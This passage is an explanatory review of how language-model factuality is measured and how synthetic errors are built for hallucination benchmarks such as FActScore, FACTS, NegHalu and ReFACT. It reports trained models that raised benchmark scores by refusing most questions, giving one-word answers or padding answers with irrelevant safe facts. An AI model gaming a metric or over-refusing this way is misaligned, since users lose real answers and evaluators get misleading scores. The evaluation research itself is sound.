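In the original VeriScore results, GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 16 models tested, at 66.5, and the best open model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 58.5. The ranking depended on the task. The small model Qwen1.5-1.8B beat one version of GPT-3.5 by 15 points on simple explanations but trailed it by 24 points on biographies. This is partly because that version of GPT-3.5 wrote unusually short answers, which VeriScore penalises.

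All three methods give a claim the same mark whether the evidence contradicts it or the checker finds no support. When people labelled 320 claims using VeriScore's search results, they found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues searched further for 15 of the inconclusive claims, confirming one and weakly contradicting another. So most of the claims that VeriScore counts against a model are inconclusive, not contradicted. This probably matters more for science than for biographies, since the detail needed to settle a claim is often in the body of a paper and not in a search snippet.

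A factuality score can depend more on the source used to check the claims than on the model being tested. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biographies against web search and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the share of supported claims fell from 35.1% with web search to 14.0% with Wikipedia. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which source was used.

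### Rewarding detail as well as accuracy

FActScore gives a perfect mark to an answer that makes one safe statement and stops. It also gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT similar scores, although GPT-4 supplied an average of 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. SAFE and VeriScore address this with a measure called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. For an answer with T claims, of which S have support:

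Precision P = S / T

Recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims gets 0. The table applies the formula to two answers, with K set at 19 and then at 5.

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 19 | F1@19 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 claims supported | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5 of 5 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

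The answer with six unsupported claims scores much higher than the one with none when K is 19, but lower when K is 5. The sensible ranking depends on how much information the question called for, which F1@K doesn't measure.

In practice, researchers set K from the answers of the models under test. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims in all the models' answers to one kind of prompt, which gave 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checking model, takes the median number of supported claims instead. A model's score can therefore change when someone adds other models to the comparison. In Amatya and colleagues' work, K for biographies ranged from 5 to 29 depending on the group of models, and one model's score for the same answers ranged from 0.44 down to 0.33. The lowest K came from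 a group that included five versions of a model trained to give one-word answers.

F1@K also rewards guessing. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

which has the same form as SimpleQA's F1. Until the answer has K supported claims, the break-even point for a guess is therefore again half the current score, so the answer that scores 0.72 would gain from any further claim with a better than 36% chance of being supported. For a medical summary that is a terrible incentive. Min and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to report precision together with the abstention rate and the average number of claims. It avoids having to choose K, and readers can decide for themselves how much the extra detail is worth.

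### Answers based on a document

Google DeepMind (2024) released FACTS Grounding, a grounded test with 1,719 examples. In December 2025 it became one of four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard.

| Part | Task | Examples | What counts as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer from a supplied document | 1,719 | The document supports every claim that needs support, and the answer addresses the request |
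| Parametric | Recall a fact without tools | 2,104 | The answer matches the reference |
| Search | Answer a hard question using web search | 1,884 | The answer matches the reference |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 1,522 | The answer covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing |

The Parametric questions reflect what many people look up, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent. Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions that five open models all answered incorrectly. For Search, every model uses the same search engine, so differences between companies' search engines don't affect the results. A typical question is when European regulators gave a certain status to a drug identified only by a database number.

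In the Multimodal part, one small error can make an answer fail. One model described a mural correctly in all four essential respects but failed because it gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had similar overall accuracy (46.1% and 44.1%) but differed on the two requirements. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in more of its answers (68.4% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions in more of its answers (64.7% against 57.3%).

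Each part has both public and private questions; Parametric, for example, has 1,052 of each. Kaggle, which hosts the leaderboard, runs all the evaluations. The main results average the public and private scores, so they don't show the gap that would appear if a developer had trained on the public questions.

A Grounding example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one example, the document is a study of pregnancy outcomes in women over 40, and the user wants a summary of the complications. A vague answer fails even if the document supports everything in it. For example, when a user asked why a company's revenue had fallen, an answer that said only that the company "faced challenges" failed.

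A Grounding score can't be compared with a FActScore, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims would pass only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A score near 70% could therefore come from a model that rarely makes unsupported claims. The test is also easier than most scientific work in one respect, because the prompt writers were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

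Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their judgments with human ratings of 320 answers. Both judges scored about 65% on the main measure, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for grounded answers and the F1 for ungrounded ones. The reported precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly rejected (of 252) | Accuracy |
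|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| A program that approves everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

The judges are better than that program at catching errors, since it catches none and its macro-F1 would be 44%. But they make too many mistakes for anyone to rely on a single verdict. Together they would have given these answers a score of about 70%, compared with 79% from the human raters. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from the judges' mistakes rather than the answers.

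Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, and three Gemini models and GPT-5 took the top four places on Grounding. Bias towards related models might have raised their scores, but it can't fully explain the ranking, because four other OpenAI models finished in the bottom five.

### Four tests, different winners

Cheng and colleagues ran 15 models on all four parts. The table gives each model's score on three of them, in percent, with its rank in brackets.

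| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 (6) | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) |
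| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 (8) | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 (9) | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 (11) | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 (12) | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 (13) | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) |
| o4-mini | 29.3 (15) | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

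ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For Grounding and Parametric, the squared rank differences add up to 402, so ρ = 1 − 2,412/3,360 = 0.28. o3 accounts for 100 of the 402 because it ranks 4th on Parametric and 14th on Grounding. For Grounding and Search, the correlation is only 0.04.

These figures are rough. With 15 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.3 to 0.7 for the correlation between Grounding and Parametric, and even this range assumes that models from the same company are independent. The two scores could be moderately related, but there is little support for using one in place of the other.

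Abstention seems to explain only part of the disagreement between the Parametric and Grounding rankings. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the Parametric questions, which lowered its accuracy there, although it was right on about half of those it attempted. But ranking the models by accuracy on attempted questions raises the correlation with Grounding only to 0.34. Remembering facts and sticking to a document seem to be largely separate skills, at least among these models.

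The leaderboard's overall score, the FACTS Score, is the average of all four parts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But the newer model scored lower on Grounding, so the Grounding score is a better guide than the average for choosing a model to summarise papers.

By March 2026 the leaders had changed, but no model led every part. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Search (85.6%), Parametric (78.9%) and the average (67.7%). GPT-5.2 led Grounding (76.2%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal (46.9%). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher on Search and Parametric than Gemini 3 Pro had in December, but its average was below Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8%. If the scoring had not changed, its Grounding and Multimodal scores must have been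 almost nine points lower in total. All these results predate the models that now lead AA-Omniscience.

### Whether training for one score raises others

Training one model to be more factual and seeing which of its scores improve is a cleaner test than ranking models that differ in many ways at once. Amatya and colleagues did this in October 2026 with five published training methods. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on collected answers, labeled to show which are better. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers during training and receives a numerical reward for each.

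Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method's published results in its original setting, but none reproduced in full. FLAME improved on ordinary training by 2.6 points of FActScore on biographies, compared with 5.6 points in the original paper. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a judge preferring FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time. In the repeat, that figure was 37.7%.

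KnowRL's result shows how a score can improve while a model becomes less useful. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its published model raised accuracy, calculated without refusals, from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as its developers had reported. But refusals rose from 10% to 93% of questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

To compare the five methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then applied them all to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each version on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, biographies, and Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests. The last two columns give VeriScore's F1@K, multiplied by 100 and calculated after a model had removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

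| Version | SimpleQA accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Biographies, F1@K | Alpaca-Fact, F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.4 | 41.6 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The only statistically significant gain in the table is FactGRPO's 1.7 points on biographies. The same training lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 18.5 points. Its overall accuracy on SimpleQA rose because it answered more often. It declined 41% of the questions, down from 81%, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 18.1% to 8.9%.

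FAITH had learned to give answers of about one word. This gave it the highest precision on biographies (37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model) but reduced the average number of supported claims per biography from 12 to 0.4. Reporting only precision would have made this look like an improvement.

FactGRPO's reward has a different weakness. It depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims have support, and hardly on whether they are relevant. One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate. This answer received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. VeriScore has the same weakness. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every version of the model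 that wrote long answers, including the untrained one.

The study is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because it used one small model, trained each version once and updated only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training steps. Full-scale training might work better. The study also cannot show that real improvements fail to carry over to other tests, because the training produced almost none. Its clearest finding is that a higher score on a method's own benchmark can come from refusing more questions, shortening answers or adding safe but irrelevant facts. To judge a reported improvement, readers need the abstention rate, the number of claims per answer and results on at least one test not used in training.

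## Making synthetic errors by negation, entity swaps and rewriting

Detection benchmarks need text with known errors, and collecting enough natural errors is slow. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), they are fairly rare, unpredictable, different between models and expensive to label. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried to find more of them by choosing the 5,000 requests to which ChatGPT's replies varied most. Three people labelled each reply, and only 977 (19.5%) contained a hallucination.

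Making errors on purpose is cheap and avoids most of this work, because the builder already knows which words are false. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used simple rules to make 1,003,355 examples from news articles, 50.2% of them false. They also tried paying online workers to label natural errors, but the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable.

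### From a true sentence to a false one

A careful builder would go through seven steps:

1. Choose a true sentence that someone could check. "More research is needed" is no use.
2. Choose an edit, such as a negation or an entity swap.
3. Apply it, using a rule, a person or a language model.
4. Test that the meaning changed. For example, *HalluPeer* (2026) discards any altered sentence that a model judges equivalent to the original.
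5. Test that the new sentence is false. A change of meaning is not enough, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Europe" mean different things and are both true.
6. Test that it reads naturally.
7. Record which words changed, so that a test can check whether a detector finds them.

Coeliac disease is an immune reaction to gluten, a protein in wheat. Five edits make this example sentence about it false: "In people with coeliac disease, about 1% of the population, eating gluten damages the small intestine, which can weaken the bones."

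| Edit | Altered part | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "which cannot weaken the bones" | The damage can weaken them |
| Entity swap | "eating lactose damages the small intestine" | Lactose, the sugar in milk, does not cause this damage |
| Number change | "about 10% of the population" | The figure is about ten times too high |
| Reversal of cause and effect | "eating gluten weakens the bones, which can damage the small intestine" | The damage to the intestine leads to the weak bones |
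| Removal of a condition | "Eating gluten damages the small intestine", with no mention of coeliac disease | Most people can eat gluten safely |

Very similar edits can fail.

| Failure | Altered part | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "small bowel" for "small intestine" | It is the same organ |
| Swap that stays true | "barley" for "gluten" | Barley contains gluten |
| Negation with the wrong scope | "may not weaken" for "can weaken" | This is true, because not every patient gets weak bones |
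| Absurd result | "about 140% of the population" | Anyone can spot it without knowing about the disease |

The scope of negation is a particular problem in science because papers often use words like "may" and "can". The negation rule that Kryściński and colleagues used adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, so it would turn "may reduce mortality" into "may not reduce mortality". The new phrase usually means "possibly does not reduce mortality", which doesn't contradict the original because both can be true. To negate the original, the new sentence would have to say that a reduction in mortality is impossible.

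*Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on errors in machine translation, describes a rule that swaps a verb's subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager". The rule skips pronouns because swapping them can produce sentences like "him contacted the manager", where the bad grammar would reveal the error. The rule should work well on "X causes Y", but a benchmark builder would have to exclude verbs like "binds", because if protein A binds protein B, then protein B also binds protein A.

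Some dataset builders don't seem to avoid absurd errors. The 1,000 synthetic pairs in *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) include statements that water boils at 150°C at sea level and that a triangle has four sides. A detector that catches such obvious errors may still miss a subtler one, such as a wrong dose.

The true statements in a test need edits too, or a detector could learn to treat every "not" as a sign of falsehood. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) includes suitable prompts, one instructing a model to add negations without changing the meaning and another instructing it to substitute synonyms. "Gluten does not leave the small intestine unharmed", for example, contains a negation but is true of people with coeliac disease.

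### Rules, human writers and a medical knowledge base

Kryściński and colleagues created training data for FactCC, a detector that checks summaries against news articles. They took sentences from the articles and negated them, or replaced a name, number or pronoun. The replacement names and numbers came from the same article. They made true variants by translating sentences into another language and back. Their program recorded where each change occurred.

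The rules use very little information about meaning. They put people, places and institutions in one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" could become "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Training on these synthetic errors still helped. FactCC's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 74% on 503 sentences from real machine-written summaries, compared with about 52% for similar models trained on existing datasets of human-written claims. Most of its mistakes involved common-sense errors in the summaries, which people spot easily but which Kryściński and colleagues found hard to write as rules.

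The source of the replacement name also affects how hard the error is to detect. *GO FIGURE* (2020) made some swaps with names from the same document and others with names from the whole collection. A program can find the error by matching words if the new name appears nowhere in the document, but otherwise detecting it requires working out who did what.

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) relied on people instead to build SciFact. Annotators read sentences in which one biomedical paper cites another and rewrote them as short claims, without seeing the cited abstract. Since papers usually describe the work they cite correctly, nearly all of these claims would have been true. An expert in language processing therefore wrote negated versions of some, avoiding obvious words like "not". One refuted claim is that major vault protein "functions to decrease tumor aggression". Only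 the word "decrease" makes it wrong, since the cited abstract reports that removing the protein inhibits tumour progression.

Other annotators then checked the claims against the abstracts, a test for falsity that FactCC's rules lacked. They marked 556 claims as supported, 337 as refuted and 516 as having too little evidence. A second round of labelling on a sample of 232 pairs gave a kappa of 0.75. The method is slow, however, and produced far fewer refuted claims than the half million false sentences made for FactCC.

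*SciClaimHunt* (2025) reduced the labour by having a Llama model write negations that are "surely false". It also changed numbers in true claims and paired true claims with the wrong papers. It labels the claims in these mismatched pairs as refuted, which is a problem because a paper on malaria, for example, fails to support a claim about solar cells but doesn't refute it.

Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, tried to make better swaps using the UMLS, a database that combines hundreds of biomedical vocabularies. Their method, KBIN, works like this:

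1. Find the biomedical terms in a claim and match each to a concept in the database.
2. Collect concepts of the same type that share a parent, such as other drugs in the same group.
3. Keep the 20 closest in meaning, judged by numerical representations of the concepts learned from medical documents.
4. Insert each concept's name and its aliases into the claim, and keep the version that reads most naturally.
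5. From the versions that remain, choose the one that a separate model rates as most likely to contradict the original.

To judge naturalness, the program uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the previous ones. A lower value means more predictable text.

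Annotators reviewed 100 altered claims from each of three methods. For each one, they assumed the original claim was true and judged whether the altered claim was false.

| Method | Readable | Definitely false | Might be true | Definitely true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swap within the same type | 83 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Language model replaces keywords | 83 | 10 | 64 | 9 |
| KBIN | 93 | 15 | 75 | 3 |

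KBIN did best, but it produced a definite falsehood only 15 times in 100. In one success, it changed "prevents" to "accelerates" in a claim about cell signalling. The random swap replaced the same word with "under care of respiratory physician (finding)".

The numbers are low because a swap contradicts the original only when the relation allows just one answer. A pure compound has one melting point at a given pressure, so a different number must be wrong. But many drugs reduce fever, so replacing "aspirin" with "ibuprofen" in "aspirin reduces fever" gives another true claim. A closely related substitute makes the sentence more plausible, but probably also more likely to be true. The model that checks for contradiction was trained on general English, so it can't be relied on to recognize facts about pharmacology.

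Wrong labels of this kind do less harm in training than in testing. Detectors trained on automatically generated claims, including KBIN's negations, reached an F1 of about 71 on SciFact, compared with 77.7 for one trained on SciFact's own claims. In a test, though, a detector that correctly accepts a mislabeled true statement is scored as wrong.

### Errors written by language models

Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to write most of HaluEval. They gave it a question, the right answer and some background text, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. The prompt described four kinds of error: contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't support. The wrong answer could be no more than about five words longer than the right one, presumably so that length wouldn't give it away.

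Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two wrong answers to each question. They then asked it to pick the correct one, although both were wrong, and kept its choice as the more convincing falsehood. In the prompt's example, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". They used similar prompts for dialogue and summaries, and made 30,000 false texts in all.

This procedure does not check that the chosen answer is false, and an answer that is too general may well be true. For example, "A road in the United States" would be a correct but useless reply to the highway question, and HaluEval would label it a hallucination.

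Later work added checks on the synthetic errors. *HAD* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors of specified types and then to judge whether each attempt met a list of criteria. GPT-4o passed 82.3% of the attempts. The failures included ignored instructions, the wrong type of error and incorrectly marked spans. Because the same model wrote and checked the errors, anything it misunderstood could get past both stages.

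In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to edit 66,552 paragraphs from research papers published between 2018 and 2021, before language models were in wide use. They randomly assigned each paragraph to receive no error or an error at the level of words, sentences or the whole paragraph, and set the severity from 1 to 3. The model generated five versions of each paragraph, with explanations of the changes. Paragraphs in the no-error group received harmless edits.

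For the false paragraphs, a program kept the version with the lowest score:

W = (P + S₁ + S₂) / 3

P is perplexity rescaled to between 0 and 1, S₁ is the similarity between the altered and original paragraphs, and S₂ is the similarity between the altered paragraph and the paper's abstract. The score favours fluent text, but it also favours the version least like the original, which is often the most absurd. One paragraph describes an Indonesian regent who took the name Raden Tumenggung Surianagara. A rejected version changed only his name and a title, which most readers would not notice. The selected version called him Raden Tumenggung Cactus and replaced a local term with "tambourine". In another example, a paragraph about learning Japanese became one about gourmet cooking.

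The instructions for level 1, the lowest severity, ask for text that "remains coherent and truthful", with slight inaccuracies, yet the paragraph still counts as hallucinated. In one rejected version of the regent's story, GPT-4o-mini listed the change from "detailed" to "intricate" among its errors, although the words mean nearly the same thing.

Three computer scientists reviewed 3,407 doubtful paragraphs and removed 129, while a language model screened the rest. The reviewers' decisions agreed with the model's on 96.6% of a sample of 1,000. But the reviewers were instructed to check whether the edit matched its label and explanation, which is easier than deciding whether a statement about nursing is true. The finished dataset has 62,596 paragraphs, only about a tenth of them from health sciences.

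Hossain and colleagues tested six open models on it. The best, Phi-4-14B, correctly judged whether a paragraph contained an error 82.1% of the time. Because 72.9% of the paragraphs contain an error, a program that flagged every paragraph would score 72.9%, and four of the six models scored lower than that.

### Adding "not" to existing benchmarks

Negation can make a true statement false or a false one true. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) uses this to test whether detectors handle "not" correctly. Its 6,257 labelled source texts came from HaluEval, BamBoo (which includes statements about research papers) and a set of biographies by GPT-3. GPT-4o added "not" once to each text to flip its label. For example, the false answer "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" became the true "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen", and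 a true remark that FC Bayern Munich play football became a false one that they do not.

Seo and colleagues then checked each result with three runs of GPT-4o, using different amounts of randomness. They kept a pair only if both the negation and the new label passed in all three runs. Rejected attempts included negating "American" as "American, not British", which leaves the meaning intact. They also discarded some pairs that had passed, to balance the labels in most of the data. They read every remaining pair and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or wrong. The final dataset, NegHalu, contains 1,950 pairs.

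The scope of negation still caused problems in NegHalu. One false sentence says that a method for summarising legal opinions has two steps, generating candidate summaries and reranking them. The negated version begins "Our approach does not involve" and then lists both steps, and NegHalu labels it as free of hallucination. This is logically defensible, because ¬(A ∧ B) is true if either A or B is false. But many readers would take the sentence to deny both steps, and the paper's title mentions reranking, which suggests that the method does include that step.

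The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four small open models on the original and negated texts. The figures for BamBoo combine its two tasks, using the counts of correct answers that Seo and colleagues report.

| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | BamBoo | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 58.3 → 47.9 | 61.7 → 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 64.6 → 40.6 | 67.9 → 46.1 |
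| Mistral-7B | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 70.1 → 41.3 | 64.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 74.7 → 61.8 | 58.7 → 50.2 |

Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons, often to about chance level, mainly because the models strongly tended to call negated text hallucinated. On the negated HaluEval texts, half of which are true, the four models together recognised 82% of the false ones and only 14% of the true ones.

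Seo and colleagues report F1 for BamBoo, which makes the decline look worse. On one of its tasks, Qwen3-4B fell from 87.7 to 22.2. Faithful statements are the positive class, and flipping the labels reduced their number from 179 to 109 out of 288. A program that called every statement faithful would therefore drop from an F1 of 77 to 55.

Seo and colleagues gave the models worked examples, asked them to reason step by step, and edited facts inside one model, but none of these remedies worked consistently. With step-by-step reasoning, no model scored above 54% on the negated HaluEval texts. When about a tenth of the texts used words such as "hardly" and "impossible", accuracy was still lower than before negation in 11 of 12 comparisons.

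Seo and colleagues conclude that the models treat "not" as just another word instead of an operation that reverses the meaning. That may be right, but a model might also flag a negated text because it doesn't answer the question. For example, "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen" is true but doesn't identify an actor who starred in the film. To separate the two explanations, a test would need true negative statements that do answer the question, such as "No" in reply to "Does this drug cross the placenta?"

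The models also have only four to eight billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning mode off, so the results are weak evidence about how today's leading models handle negation. They are still a good reason for test builders to include true negated statements and to report accuracy on true and false statements separately.

### Scientific errors that these edits seldom produce

When language models summarise research, they often make a result sound more general than it is. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models may have different rates. For example, "The drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks" becomes "the drug reduces pain",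 which is easy to overlook because the remaining words are almost unchanged from the source. Removing details such as the sample and duration would imitate this error, but neither FactCC nor KBIN includes that edit.

Swaps also rarely imitate misread statistics. One SciFact abstract reports that bariatric (weight-loss) surgery was associated with resolution of diabetes, with a hazard ratio of 9.29. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups. The event here is recovery, so a value above 1 favors surgery, but the same value would count against surgery if the event were death. A model could copy 9.29 correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A number swap doesn't reproduce this error, because it changes the figure and leaves the conclusion as it was.

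Natural errors can also spread through an answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), an expert asked a system about "BVI noise" (blade vortex interaction noise). The system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong kind of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent and might have convinced a non-expert. If a builder had instead swapped the term in a finished paragraph, the surrounding sentences would still have described blade noise, and a detector could have noticed the mismatch without knowing any acoustics.

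*FLAWS* (2025) gets closer to such errors by dropping the fixed list of edits. A model identifies a paper's key claims, then rewrites passages to introduce a conceptual flaw that undermines one of them. The flaw has to fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone. From 623 papers, GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025. Some models occasionally refused to write false science. This approach could produce overstated conclusions and misread statistics, but confirming that they are false is harder than checking a changed number against the original, because the checker has to understand the paper.

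## ReFACT: synthetic errors in science answers

ReFACT (Reddit False And Correct Texts) tests whether a model can find a false statement in a short answer to a science question. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took the original answers from r/AskScience, a moderated Reddit forum where readers vote replies up or down. They introduced errors by negating statements or replacing entities, and three people reviewed each altered answer.

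Those votes were the main check that the original answers were true. Wang and colleagues kept questions with a score of at least 4 and took only the top-scoring answer to each. They also required each question and answer to total between 500 and 1,000 characters. These filters left 10,282 pairs.

### Making the false answers

Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, rewrote the answers. It first picked out the sentences that stated facts. For a negation, it wrote a negated version of each one, which had to be false without contradicting the rest of the answer, and then chose the most convincing version.

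Entity replacement took four more steps:

1. Choose a key phrase, ideally a technical term that is not in the question and that a layperson would find hard to check.
2. Find every other mention of the same thing, so that all of them change together.
3. Write a false replacement for each mention.
4. Discard synonyms, using a separate model that judges whether one text implies another.

The examples in the prompt vary in quality. One changes "the air" to "contaminated surfaces" in a sentence about how COVID-19 most commonly spreads, making a plausible but false claim. Another concerns driplines, the limits beyond which an atomic nucleus falls apart, and changes "driplines" to "stabilitylines". A model could reject that answer because the word is unfamiliar, without knowing any nuclear physics. If Gemma followed this example often, some items test vocabulary more than science.

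The synonym filter checks only that the meaning changed, so reviewers had to decide whether the new answer was false. They compared it with the question and the original answer, and accepted it if it was coherent, relevant and factually wrong, and if every change was marked. An item passed if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. In the final batch of 400, 58% of negations and 57% of replacements passed. KBIN's success rate was far lower, although its annotators could also answer "might be true".

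The finished benchmark has 1,001 items, of which 527 are negations and 474 are replacements. At the final pass rates, producing them would take

527 / 0.58 + 474 / 0.57 ≈ 909 + 832 ≈ 1,740

candidates and about 5,200 individual reviews. The real number was probably higher, because Wang and colleagues improved their prompts before the final batch.

Pairs of reviewers agreed 72.56% of the time, which implies that the three reviewers split on roughly 41% of candidates. All three pairs agree when a decision is unanimous, but only one pair agrees when it is two to one. If u is the share of unanimous decisions, then u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.7256, so u is about 0.59. If half of the splits went in the candidate's favour, about a third of the items in the benchmark were included over one reviewer's objection.

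If each reviewer accepted 58% of candidates, kappa would be about 0.44, compared with 0.75 for SciFact. Reviewers could reject an item because it was incoherent or because it was true, so their disagreements don't give a rate of wrong labels. The paper calls the reviewers experts but does not give their qualifications.

### One answer through all the tasks

A sample item in the *ReFACT* (2025) repository begins with the question of why there are no saltwater amphibians. The original answer is that there is one, the crab-eating frog, which can keep "osmotic equilibrium" with salt water. This means its body fluids are about as concentrated as the surrounding water, so it doesn't dry out. The altered answer has "osmotic disequilibrium" instead.

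The item goes through four tasks, each independent of the others:

1. Judging one answer. The model gets the question with one version of the answer and decides whether all of it is correct. It should accept the original and, in a separate trial, reject the altered version.
2. Comparing two answers. The model gets both versions in random order and picks the correct one.
3. Locating the error. The model gets the altered answer, along with the information that some terms in it are wrong, and lists those terms. If the edit was a negation, it has to return the whole altered sentence.
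4. Correcting the error. The prompt replaces "osmotic disequilibrium" with a blank, and the model supplies the missing words.

The third task uses a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU). If P is the set of words that the model marks and G is the set of altered words, then

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Marking "osmotic disequilibrium" scores 1, and marking "disequilibrium" alone scores 1/2. Marking "osmotic disequilibrium with a saltwater environment" scores 2/6, because two of the six words are in G. Marking "crab-eating frog" scores 0.

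The fourth task's name, "Correcting", is misleading because the model isn't given the wrong term. It has to guess the exact words that a Reddit user chose, so an alternative such as "osmotic balance" would fail. Wang and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, but it gave high scores to plainly wrong terms. Neither exact matching nor BERTScore can distinguish a good synonym from an error, so the low scores on this task are weak evidence that models can't repair a mistake.

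ReFACT has no correction task for negations because preliminary experiments showed that models could reverse them almost trivially. Reversing a negation isn't evidence of scientific knowledge, since a model that knows which sentence is negated can often restore the original by deleting "not".

### Scores from 2024 and early 2025

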